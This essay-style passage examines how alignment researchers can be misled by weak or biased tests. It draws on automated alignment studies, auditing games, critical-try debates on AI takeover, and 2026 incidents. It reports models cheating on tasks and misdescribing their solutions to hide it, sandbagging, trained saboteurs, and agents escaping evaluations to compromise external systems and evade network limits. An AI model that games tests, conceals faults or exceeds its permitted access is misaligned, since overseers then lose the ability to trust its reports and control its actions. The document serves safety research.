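Conceptual alignment research includes descriptions of how AI could become dangerous, overall strategies for preventing this, and proposals that nobody can test yet. One of Carlsmith's examples is AI safety via debate, a 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues in which two AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge spot mistakes she would miss on her own. Carlsmith notes that some claims that used to be purely theoretical can now be tested because models are more capable.

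A single agenda, such as debate, can raise all three kinds of question. Researchers can measure whether people judge more accurately after hearing a debate, and they can prove theorems about ideal debaters. But for now they must rely mostly on argument to assess whether debate would still work if the debaters were far cleverer than the judge. Someone could therefore be justifiably confident in the experiments and theorems but overconfident about the agenda as a whole.

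Carlsmith compares conceptual research to philosophy and futurism, where disagreements are widespread and hard to resolve. This is a problem for premise 3, that persistent researchers produce evidence the field can use to tell good approaches from bad. A determined advocate can keep a conceptual idea alive for decades, which helps if the idea is good. But an advocate of a bad idea can hold out just as long, so the field may never narrow its range of approaches.

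How much this matters depends on how much conceptual research the field needs. Some people think it is the only kind that matters, and others think it is nearly irrelevant. Carlsmith expects that building safe superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, will require some conceptual research. But he is cautiously optimistic about a nearer goal, AI that can safely do alignment research as well as the best human experts. He thinks researchers can probably reach that goal mainly through experiments.

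### Fast feedback on measurable failures

For some measurable problems, feedback is now very fast. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) assigned AI agents to fix ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful). The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a model made by Anthropic, where two of the three researchers worked.

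Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the earlier results, propose a training method, and use it to train a small model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and the agent shared the result with the others. Across all runs, the agents proposed 1,601 methods.

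For all ten problems, the best-scoring method also improved the model's behaviour on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In simulated conversations meant to provoke misbehaviour, models trained with these methods did better than the untrained model in almost every comparison.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the problems, giving each up to eight hours. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. A method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the human researchers 20 percent.

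Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The humans had no chance to see a result and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' score is the best of roughly 150 noisy ones. Part of the agents' advantage may therefore have come from feedback rather than better initial ideas.

Another result supports this interpretation. The team started 30 new runs from human ideas and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. An agent given a human idea had to try it faithfully first, but could abandon it if something else clearly worked better. Both sets reached about the same scores. If ideas are this easy to test, a researcher's starting belief, even an overconfident one, may do little harm or good as long as she is willing to give it up.

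The agents also seem to have benefited from sharing their results. On sycophancy, preventing them from reading each other's findings cut the score from 23.3 to 17.1 percent. Each condition was run only once, so this is weak evidence, but it fits Rosenstock and colleagues' finding that groups gain nothing from restricting communication when learning is easy.

The agents also did not need a wide variety of ideas. For sycophancy, 98 percent of the methods they proposed used the same basic approach, and across the ten problems, broader exploration was not associated with higher scores. When another approach worked better, as it did for jailbreaks, they switched to it. Requiring the agents to propose more novel methods led to a method that, in the simulated conversations, did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

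All of this depends on having something to measure. Chen and colleagues point out that some failures may be too new or too rare to have a benchmark, and that others may appear only when an AI system works on its own for days, so researchers would need many long runs to observe them reliably. They worry that alignment would then progress more slowly than AI capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. Their benchmarks are also only proxies for how a model behaves in use. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research on hard-to-check tasks could contain systematic errors that nobody notices, leading people to believe wrongly that they have succeeded.

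### How poor feedback breeds overconfidence

In the invented example, each researcher's starting confidence was simply given. But people's confidence depends partly on past feedback, and poor-quality feedback tends to make them overconfident.

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked when people should trust an expert's intuition. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement, while Klein had studied the skill of people such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. They concluded that people develop skilled intuition only if their environment has reliable cues and they get enough practice to learn them, with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

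Some nurses in neonatal intensive care meet these conditions and can tell that a baby is developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests show it. Experts who make long-term political forecasts do not meet them. Kahneman and Klein cite a long study by Philip Tetlock in which such experts did no better than untrained people who read newspapers.

People cannot tell by introspection which position they are in. Kahneman once interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell how each would perform. Statistics from the training school showed that these assessments had almost no predictive value, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. Kahneman and Klein explain that confidence often depends on how well a person's information fits together rather than on how good it is, so repetitive, flimsy evidence tends to produce too much confidence.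 Ten similar experiments with the same result can feel like ten tests, even if they provide little more evidence than one.

A person can also be an expert at one part of a job and not at another. Kahneman and Klein give the example of a financial analyst who is good at judging whether a company will do well, but not whether its shares are underpriced. Professionals like this may get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgements, which supports their confidence. The feedback on their long-term judgements is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous", so it doesn't stop them from becoming confident in those too.

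An alignment researcher may well be in the same position. She finds out within hours whether her code works, and perhaps within weeks whether her method improves a benchmark. She may become very good at these tasks and know it. She gets far less feedback on whether her agenda would control an AI system that could do serious harm, and may not notice how much less she knows about that. Kahneman and Klein did not study alignment researchers, and were writing about quick intuitive judgements, whereas a researcher can spend months on an argument. But when there is little data, choosing which agenda to back must also rest heavily on intuition.

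Early luck can make the problem worse. Kahneman and Klein warn that people who succeed by chance are prone to an illusion of skill. In the invented example, 16 percent of unsound agendas pass their first two weak tests. A researcher who began 70 percent confident in her agenda should be 84 percent confident after it passes both. If she also takes the results as proof of her judgement, she will be more confident than that.

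By contrast, Kahneman and Klein observe that people in professions with clear feedback and direct consequences for error, such as weather forecasters and engineers, seem to know the limits of their expertise. If alignment researchers lack that kind of feedback, their working conditions will already encourage overconfidence, so they don't need the added encouragement that premise 2 might seem to support. This overconfidence won't necessarily preserve a variety of approaches, since people who all see the same weak evidence can become overconfident about the same agenda.

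## When the available tests can mislead everyone

Patient researchers can make up for a shortage of tests by running more, but that doesn't help if the tests all share a flaw. Each new result then repeats the same mistake and makes it look better supported.

### Noise and bias

A traveller wants to know whether her suitcase is under the airline's 23-kilogram limit. It weighs 24 kilograms. Her bathroom scale gives readings that scatter around the true weight by about a kilogram. If she weighs the case 100 times, the average will probably be within 0.1 kilograms of the true weight, because the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of readings.

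Now suppose the scale also reads two kilograms too low. After a single reading of 22, she should still be unsure, since the scatter alone leaves about a one in six chance that the case is over the limit. After 100 readings that average 22, she will be practically certain that it is under, even though the scale still reads two kilograms too low. The expected squared error of an average of n readings is σ²/n + b², where σ is the scatter of one reading and b is the bias, so taking more readings shrinks only the first term.

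Misleading results in Zollman's simulations come from random noise, so a stubborn researcher can help by holding her view until the noise averages out. But suppose every experiment overstated the success rate of the worse method, A, by one percentage point. A would appear to succeed 50.9 percent of the time, and B 50.0 percent. A stubborn supporter of B would hold out longer than her colleagues, but with enough trials she too would wrongly conclude that A is better.

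### Judgements that are hard to check

Relying on proxies exposes alignment researchers to bias. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes how a bias could survive a large and careful research effort.

Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research needed to make the next generation of agents safe. For each new generation, people and agents together produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new agent is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). If the assessment is good enough, the company deploys the agent. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing the research are not trying to sabotage it, but argue that the assessment could still be catastrophically wrong.

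Bowkis and colleagues' argument depends on the difference between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, and experts agree on whether someone has met them. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, though some are still easy to check. For example, it is hard to specify exactly what a bus looks like, but anyone can spot one in a photograph. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, so that people tend to err in the same direction and asking more people doesn't help.

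Deciding what a proxy implies is a task of this kind. Alignment researchers study a new agent's answers to honesty tests, its internal activity, and the behaviour of weaker models. Someone then has to judge how much these proxies reveal about what the agent would do if it could cause serious harm.

The combined results are just as hard to check. Each paper may be right within its stated uncertainty, but papers that share an assumption will all be wrong if it is false. The papers may also use the same methods, and their reviewers may have the same blind spots. AI agents add to the problem because copies of one model share the same training. An assessor could simplify the task by relying on a few key papers, but the conclusion would then depend on who chose them.

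Bowkis and colleagues offer an argument rather than an experiment, and they do not estimate how often such errors would occur. But simple arithmetic shows how large the effect of a shared assumption can be.

### Ten papers with one assumption in common

Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next agent is not scheming. All ten rely on the same theory of how agents behave. The researchers' example includes no figures, so the figures here are invented.

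Suppose ten papers each report a favourable result. A safe system would produce this result 90 percent of the time, and an unsafe system 30 percent of the time. But there is a 20 percent chance that an assumption shared by all ten papers is false, in which case an unsafe system would also produce the result 90 percent of the time.

An assessor who overlooks the assumption will count each paper as 3 to 1 evidence for safety (0.9 / 0.3). If she treats the ten papers as independent, she multiplies the ratios and gets 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to 1.

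The correct calculation compares the probability of getting all ten results from a safe system with the probability of getting them from an unsafe one. A safe system produces all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 0.349, whether or not the assumption is true. For an unsafe system, the probability is 0.3¹⁰, or about 0.000006, if the assumption is true and 0.349 if it is false. Weighting these by 80 and 20 percent gives an overall probability of 0.0697 for an unsafe system. The ten papers therefore favour safety by 0.349 / 0.0697, or about 5 to 1. If the assessor began with even odds, the chance that the system is unsafe is now one in six, but she thinks it is about one in 59,000.

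| Favourable papers | Odds for safety if the assessor overlooks the assumption | Odds for safety with a 20% chance that it is false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 2.1 to 1 |
| 2 | 9 to 1 | 3.5 to 1 |
| 5 | 243 to 1 | 4.9 to 1 |
| 10 | 59,049 to 1 | 5.0 to 1 |
| 20 | about 3.5 billion to 1 | 5.0 to 1 |

The odds cannot rise above 5 to 1, because there is always a one in five chance that an unsafe system would have passed as easily as a safe one. The first five papers bring the assessor's odds close to that limit, and the rest add almost nothing.

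She can make a serious mistake even if she knows about the assumption. If she allows for a 20 percent chance of failure in each paper separately, each one favours safety by 2.1 to 1, and multiplying ten of them together gives about 2,000 to 1. This is a mistake because the papers would fail together. Even if she recognises that, being overconfident about the assumption will make her overconfident in her conclusion. If she thinks the assumption has only a 2 percent chance of being false, the ten papers favour safety by 50 to 1.

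The good results should even make her trust the assumption less. If she initially thought the system had a 50 percent chance of being safe, the probability that the assumption is false rises from 20 to 33 percent, because ten good results in a row are more likely if unsafe systems can produce them too.

### Whether models behave the same way when tested

Many alignment tests assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in real use, but models can often tell when they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a model because the model so often said it was being tested. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports earlier work in which models misbehaved more when researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising a test.

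*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a tentative experiment that suggests how easily a test could mislead people. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs on a task designed to tempt it to cheat. When peralice added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the figure fell to 7 percent. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it. Fable 5.2 therefore looks 23 percentage points better than Fable 5.1 without the line and 46 points better with it.

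Fable 5.2 also cheated so rarely on most of peralice's other tests that Anthropic seemed to have solved the problem. Closer inspection showed that the model had misdescribed some of its solutions in ways that hid the cheating. It also cheated on an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws.

Other evidence is more reassuring. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues which found that reasoning models' statements that they are being tested have little effect on what they do. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (2026), Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger gave an automated auditor real instructions, tools and code to build its tests from. Their measure of how realistic the tests looked rose from 4.6 to 32.8 percent, but how often models cheated did not change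 significantly.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a bias in the other direction, with some models respecting warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in use. A biased test can therefore be good enough for comparing models if the bias is similar for all of them, but it is less useful for deciding whether any of them is safe enough.

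### Copying what looks successful

A misleading test does more damage when researchers use it to decide whose ideas to adopt. Louis and Dubova (2026), in *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, studied this in 2,301 simulations of scientific communities of 20 to 200 members. The simulated scientists investigate an artificial world with three to eight variables, where patches of regular structure are surrounded by random noise. Each scientist's theory is a small neural network fitted to their data. Over 300 rounds, the community runs 2,500 experiments. Its members share data and sometimes replace part of their theory with part of someone else's.

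The scientists judge a theory by its perceived success, meaning how well it fits the data they have collected. Louis and Dubova also measured its actual success, using new data points drawn from the artificial world and never shown to the scientists.

They varied how strongly scientists preferred to copy theories that looked successful. If we ignore a separate preference for members of one's own community, the chance that a scientist copies a particular colleague is proportional to exp(q / T), where q is how much better the colleague's theory looks than the worst one. Appearances hardly matter when T is large, but when T is small, nearly everyone who copies chooses from the few theories that look best.

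In every condition, theories looked better than they were, even when the scientists learned nothing from each other. As the world became more complex, the theories' perceived success stayed about the same while their actual success fell.

A stronger preference for apparent success made theories look slightly better on average (a correlation of 0.17) but did not improve them (−0.05). It mainly narrowed the gap between the best and worst theories. The worst quarter had a median error of 114 in communities with a strong preference, compared with 168 in communities with none. But in communities that were good at recognising sound theories, the best quarter had a median error of 88 with a strong preference, compared with 68 with none. Scientists with a strong preference also ended up with theories that made much more similar predictions, which left fewer alternatives to build on.

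Louis and Dubova then had an algorithm adjust each community's habits to maximise perceived success. It settled on strong copying and on the most flexible theories, the ones most able to fit random noise. The resulting communities ranked at the 81st percentile for perceived success and the 32nd for actual success, compared with communities whose habits were set at random.

These scientists could correct their mistake more easily than the traveller. They judge theories on the same data they used to build them, so new data from neglected parts of their world would expose the bad theories. Nobody yet has such data for an alignment agenda meant for dangerous systems.

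Louis and Dubova do suggest that copying suits problems where avoiding failures matters more than finding an excellent solution. A company choosing between existing safety methods may have that kind of problem. Copying is more likely to hurt a field that is still looking for one method that works, because finding an excellent solution matters more there than avoiding failures.

### Fixing problems until none are visible

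Unlike the traveller's scale, a test can become less reliable with use if people keep changing a system until it passes.

Engineers normally try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that humanity will probably survive if that works for AI, so people who want to reduce the risk should concentrate on the ways this process could fail.

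A test can mislead everyone when it rewards hiding problems. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers for reducing the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers may fix some errors, but they can earn the same reward by making the software fail silently. The error count falls, but customers see no benefit, and their experience probably gets worse over time.

Wentworth thinks a standard way of training AI models has the same effect. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's responses, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. This removes some faults that the raters notice, but a response with a fault they overlook can still get a high rating, so training also favours faults that people tend to miss, even if nobody intends it. Wentworth considers this one of the likelier ways for alignment to fail. A company notices problems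 in advance, trains until it can no longer see them, and ends up with problems that are harder to see. Bowkis and colleagues make the same point about research by AI agents. If the agents learn from human approval, their remaining errors will be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

Suppose developers try 100 different changes to a model that misbehaves in a test. Ten of the changes fix the underlying fault, and another 30 only teach the model to behave well in that test. Forty changes pass, but three quarters of them leave the fault in place. Repeating the test cannot separate the two groups, even if it was a good way to find the fault.

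How serious this is depends on how much easier it is to hide a fault than to fix it, and Wentworth has no measurements of that. Chen and colleagues' results are mildly encouraging because the best methods their agents found also improved behaviour on a benchmark the agents had never seen. This is evidence that the models learned more than how to pass particular tests, although the unseen benchmark could share a flaw with the others.

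Wentworth considers the objection that real organisations constantly reward people for hiding problems, yet humanity has survived. He replies that such problems are often discovered only after a disaster, and that until now human abilities have been too limited for such a disaster to kill everyone.

He also points out that trial and error works badly when people don't know what to look for. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but its effects on health were not obvious and took a long time to appear. Only a large-scale test lasting decades would have revealed them.

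### Planting known faults

Security managers can test airport screeners by hiding a fake weapon in a suitcase. Alignment researchers can check their tests in a similar way. They train a fault into a model and give the model to auditors who don't know what the fault is. Because the researchers planted the fault, they can tell whether the auditors have found it.

In the ten-paper example, a check like this is worth far more than another paper. The test reveals an unsafe system 70 percent of the time if the shared assumption is true, but only 10 percent of the time if it is false. If researchers plant a fault and the test finds it, the chance that the assumption is false falls from 20 percent to about 3.4 percent, and the ten papers now favour safety by 29 to 1. If the test also finds a second, independent fault, the ratio rises to nearly 200 to 1.

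Auditors have had some successes. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) reports that an AI agent found seven of ten planted behaviours. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of Anthropic's pre-release audit. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and mixed them with two harmless ones. A human auditor working with an automated one correctly identified all five within two hours.

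The automated auditor caught only one of the three saboteurs on its own. It had usually flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but it left those warnings out when it combined thousands of transcripts into one report. The saboteurs were also relatively easy to catch, because Treutlein and colleagues had not trained them to hide the sabotage.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the task harder in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery and a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, in 56 models and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator then had ten guesses at what was wrong with each model. It was right in 35.5 percent of runs when it could only talk to the model, and in 58 percent with the best additional tool.

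How often the tools led to the right answer depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. The best tool did so in 86.6 percent of runs on the easiest group of models. On the hardest group, the average across tools was 22.2 percent, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a benchmark built around one kind of training could create false confidence in tools that fail on harder models.

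Given figures like these, a clean audit may be only weak evidence that a model is safe. Suppose an auditor never accuses a harmless model. If it catches 87 percent of faulty models, a harmless model is more than 7 times as likely as a faulty one to pass the audit, but if it catches 22 percent, a harmless model is only 1.3 times as likely to pass.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, where a model conceals what it can do. One team trained some models to underperform on certain tests, and a second team tried to identify them. The second team misclassified most of the models, flagging harmless ones and missing a real sandbagger. It did somewhat better when it was allowed to train the models. Training on a single correct answer reliably restored the sandbaggers' full performance, but it sometimes improved harmless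 models too, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it.

Tests with planted faults also assume that real faults resemble the planted ones. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder and colleagues examined 33 models that other researchers had trained in this narrow way. They found that the training had left stronger traces inside the models than realistic training would. An auditor could therefore do well on planted faults and miss a fault that arose by accident. Researchers also can't plant faults they haven't thought of, and auditors who succeed with today's models may fail with more capable ones. If there is a 10 percent chance that success with planted faults is no evidence of success with real ones, that still limits how much the assessor can learn. This limit is higher than the previous one, and researchers can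 raise it further by planting many different kinds of fault.

### When a dissenter helps

Suppose the evidence supports a 20 percent chance that a shared assumption is false, but one researcher is 70 percent sure of it. She is overconfident, so she may spend two years on an independent test that her colleagues consider a waste of time. If she is right, she exposes a bias that more papers of the usual kind would have hidden. If she is wrong, her colleagues have better grounds for trusting their tests. They benefit either way, as long as she reports what she finds and they believe her. Ulcer research needed someone like her after 1954, because repeating Palmer's study with the same stain would only have strengthened the wrong conclusion.

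A dissenter may also need a strong prior to withstand the pressure to conform. In Louis and Dubova's simulations, the scientists whose theories look worst on the available data are the most likely to copy someone else. A theory that is right about something nobody has examined may look bad on that data, and its owner is then likely to give it up. Louis and Dubova gave all the scientists in a given simulation the same strategy, so they did not test how much a single dissenter would help.

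An overconfident researcher can also distrust a test merely because her agenda fails it, and look for one that it passes. Suppose she has three independent weak tests, each of which a sound agenda passes 60 percent of the time and an unsound one 40 percent. If she runs all three and reports only the best result, she can report a pass for 78 percent of unsound agendas and 94 percent of sound ones. A reported pass is then only 1.2 times as likely for a sound agenda as for an unsound one, but readers who think she ran one test will assume it is 1.5 times as likely. If many researchers do this, the field will run more tests without getting better at telling which agendas work.

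Colleagues can judge whether a researcher really distrusts a test by how she treats results she likes. If she does, she will discount the test when her own agenda passes, and she can say in advance what result on her preferred test would count against her. Someone who rejects every test and proposes no replacement gives her colleagues nothing to learn from, even if her suspicions are correct. She can make a better case by deliberately training a fault into a model. If the shared test misses it, other people can repeat the demonstration without sharing her confidence.

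## When the real test needs a dangerous system

Researchers can expose a flawed test by planting faults in a model, as long as the model is safe to run. But they most want to know how an AI system would behave if it could do serious harm, and they can observe that directly only if someone gives a system that power.

### What makes a try critical

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI alignment, gave the best-known statement of the problem in *AGI Ruin* (2022), which lists his reasons for expecting advanced AI to kill everyone. He writes that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try" at running a system so intelligent that it would kill everybody on Earth if it were unaligned. He thinks people could solve alignment with a hundred years and unlimited retries. He accepts that they can learn a good deal from weaker systems first, but says that a failure on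 the critical try would leave nobody alive to learn from it.

In *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), Joe Carlsmith finds that the phrase "critical try" can apply too broadly. Someone who sips from a new bottle of water is making a critical try, because if the water is poisoned she won't be able to learn from her mistake. Nobody worries about this, since the water is almost certainly fine. A critical try is worrying only when failure is reasonably likely. People also sometimes get complicated things right the first time. For example, they landed on the moon after practising in lower-stakes conditions similar enough to teach them what they needed to know.

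Carlsmith defines the "first critical try" more precisely, as the point when people start relying on an AI system not to try to take over. They reach it when a system gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could kill or disempower all humans if it tried. Before then, people are safe from a takeover because no AI could manage one.

Several AI agents might also have the advantage between them. Carlsmith distinguishes four cases.

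| Kind of advantage | What it means | Prospects for preventing it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One agent could take over without help from other AIs | People can try to keep the rest of the world strong enough to stop any single agent |
| Coordination | A group of agents could take over together, and is able to coordinate | Harder, because people may need some agents to restrain others, though they could try to block coordination |
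| Short-term correlation | Humans would lose control if enough agents sought power within a short period, even separately | Harder still, because blocking coordination would not be enough |
| Long-term correlation | The same, but over a long period | Easier than the short-term case, because people have time to notice and correct each attempt |

Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no single agent ever gets this advantage, but he expects that some group of agents eventually will get it if AI development continues unabated. The boundary may also be blurry, since any takeover attempt has only some chance of success, and each new system may have a slightly better chance than the last.

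### Three claims in one phrase

People who talk about the first critical try may be making any of three claims:

- Such a try will happen.
- What researchers learn from weaker systems will not carry over to it.
- It will come without warning.

Some of these claims can be true when others are false. The first moon landing was a critical try for the astronauts, but what engineers had learned from earlier flights carried over, and everyone knew when the landing would happen. A company might know that its next model could take over the world and still have no way to find out whether it would. Results can also fail to carry over from one harmless model to another, in which case the researchers can try again.

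Each claim casts doubt on a different premise of the argument for useful overconfidence. The community can't recover from a critical try that goes wrong, contrary to premise 5. If results don't carry over, persistent researchers may produce a lot of evidence without learning which approaches would work on a dangerous system, so premise 3 fails. If there is no warning, people may not realise it is time to act on their evidence, which is a problem for premise 4.

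Carlsmith says people won't necessarily know when the first critical try is happening. He also points out that a company can make a critical try without relying on its system's good intentions. If the company runs a system because it believes the system is too weak to cause a disaster, everyone's safety may depend on that belief being correct. A company that underestimates its system could make a critical try while thinking it is running a routine test.

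### Why results from weaker systems may not carry over

*All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark* argues that every technical agenda faces this problem, because nobody can experiment on a superintelligent system before one exists. Researchers instead study whatever they think will be most informative about one. But all their observations come from a world without superintelligence and may lack details that turn out to matter, so the results may no longer hold once AI systems surpass humans.

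This applies to theory as much as to experiments. A mathematician who reasons about an ideal superintelligent agent still relies on a picture of the world that she formed without encountering one. The essay gives the example of Newton's law of gravity, which does not quite predict the orbit of Mercury. Astronomers needed Einstein's theory to explain the discrepancy, which comes from the strong curvature of space and time near the Sun. Watching Jupiter for longer would not have helped them. *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* makes a harsher comparison, to a space agency that builds rockets out of wood and cites its switch from maple to oak as progress towards a material that can withstand burning fuel.

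These comparisons show only that results can fail to carry over. To conclude that alignment results will fail too, we need specific reasons to expect the problem to change, and Yudkowsky gives several.

A system can't show what it would do with an opportunity it has never had. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, which goes on to criticise this argument, illustrates it with AIs that replace people with puppets. Developers can't reward a system for refusing to do this if it never had the option during training. They could stage a similar temptation in a toy setting, but Yudkowsky expects that training a system to resist it would produce only local patches, which would almost certainly break in a superintelligence.

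At some level of ability, an AI might also start behaving well to deceive its developers about its faults. Yudkowsky guesses, for lack of better information, that this would begin about halfway through the sequence of alignment problems. If so, around half of the problems would first arise in systems that might already be hiding them.

He also expects AI abilities to grow in bursts that break many safeguards at once, and he compares this with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, and for a long time people's desires led them to do so well enough. Then, very quickly by evolutionary standards, people invented contraception and much else, and their desires no longer reliably led them to have more descendants.

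Yudkowsky grants that researchers could deliberately produce some of these later problems early and study them. But they would need to foresee all the lethal ones and reproduce them accurately enough that the solutions still worked on the real problems.

### What researchers can learn beforehand

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepts that there will be a first critical try, but says Yudkowsky often slides from there to the claim that nobody can learn about alignment from experiments and failures beforehand, which Christiano rejects. *AGI Ruin* does not go quite that far, since it says that weaker systems can provide all sorts of information. The two men actually disagree about how much of that information will still apply on the critical try.

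Christiano thinks most alignment work can be tested without a dangerous system. Researchers can experiment on toy models of alignment failures. They can also measure their progress toward standards for understanding a model's internal workings that they can't yet meet. Developers can keep training a system as it gradually becomes more intelligent, so that each adjustment covers only a small change, instead of aligning a weak system and then leaping to a very strong one. Christiano expects plenty of intermediate systems, because training selects for impressive performance and therefore against any AI that hides what it can do.

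He prefers to compare AI training with animal breeding, because developers, unlike natural selection, can deliberately shape what they get. He thinks humans bred for friendliness would probably be friendly across the whole range of present human behaviour, though their friendliness might break down far beyond it.

Christiano also disputes the argument about concealment. He says researchers can study deception in advance. If they fail to solve it, they die whatever other problems it was hiding, and if they succeed, they can see those problems and work on them. So he thinks this concealment has little effect on the overall chance of success. His reply assumes that researchers will have time to deal with the remaining problems once they can see them, which may not be true if AI abilities grow in sudden bursts, as Yudkowsky expects.

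Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how smoothly AI systems will improve. Evidence from one model is usually a fair guide to the next if the next is only slightly more capable, but it may be a poor guide after a large jump in capability.

Christiano is about as worried as Yudkowsky that companies won't be forced to solve alignment until it is too late, because he thinks they will probably be able to build valuable products without solving it. He thinks this makes the problem much harder for institutions but not much harder scientifically. He is fairly hopeful about premise 3, that researchers can produce useful evidence, but much less hopeful about premise 4, that people will act on it in time.

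### Taking smaller steps

*All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark* agrees with Wentworth about the value of trial and error, but adds that people can partly choose how much of it is possible.

Some of its proposals are meant to make results more likely to hold for more powerful models. Researchers could build theories that predict what happens when a model gains a particular ability, and check them against earlier models. Developers could measure each model's effects continuously, including after release. Other proposals would narrow the gap between one model and the next. A developer would test only models slightly more powerful than the last, and ideally would not train a new one until it could show that the current one is adequately aligned and explain why. Going slowly would help with both aims. Strong defences, including weaker AI systems that people already trust, would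 limit the damage from any failure.

*Putting up Bumpers*, from Anthropic's alignment team, describes a related strategy of concentrating on catching and fixing misalignment in early systems, even if nobody knows how to prevent it. The title refers to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter.

Small steps are not enough by themselves, as an invented example shows. Suppose a developer could make one large leap in capability with a 20 percent chance of a serious alignment failure, or ten small steps with a 2 percent chance each. The chance of at least one failure across the ten steps is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent, which is hardly better. But if the developer can catch and repair nine out of ten failures on the small steps, because each is modest enough to notice and survive, the chance of a failure that nobody can repair falls to about 2 percent, so almost all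 the benefit comes from being able to recover.

One of the ten steps may still give a system a decisive advantage, and a failure on that step would be hard to repair. The essay accepts that large mistakes could be fatal however carefully people proceed. It also says that most of its proposals would require much less economic and political competition over AI.

### What the incidents of 2026 revealed

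In 2026, AI agents broke into real computer systems without permission. These incidents provided some ground truth well before any AI could take over the world.

The largest incident began in July, when OpenAI agents escaped a cybersecurity evaluation. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* (2026) reports that the agents were trying to complete their assignment when they reached outside infrastructure, compromised external accounts and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

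On 26 August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* It reported that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. They seemed to have done so mainly to understand how the evaluation was scored. It took people a week to learn who was responsible and about six weeks to get a detailed account of why.

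The next well-documented escape was much smaller, and OpenAI noticed it much sooner. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026) reports that on 20 September an agent in training, which was supposed to work offline, got around network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. It then paused training, evaluation and any use of tools for its most capable models until it had added further precautions. OpenAI may have learned from the July incident how to catch such behaviour faster, but the two incidents are too different to show that.

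Other failures may have gone unnoticed for longer. Another OpenAI model gained access to an Australian health system database. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company was still reviewing what its newer models had done during testing and said it might find more incidents.

None of these accounts mentions an earlier test that predicted the July attack or the September escape. OpenAI meant to isolate both groups of agents, so it presumably expected its barriers to hold. After July it had every reason to know that agents might get out, but this did not reveal the particular gap the September agent would use.

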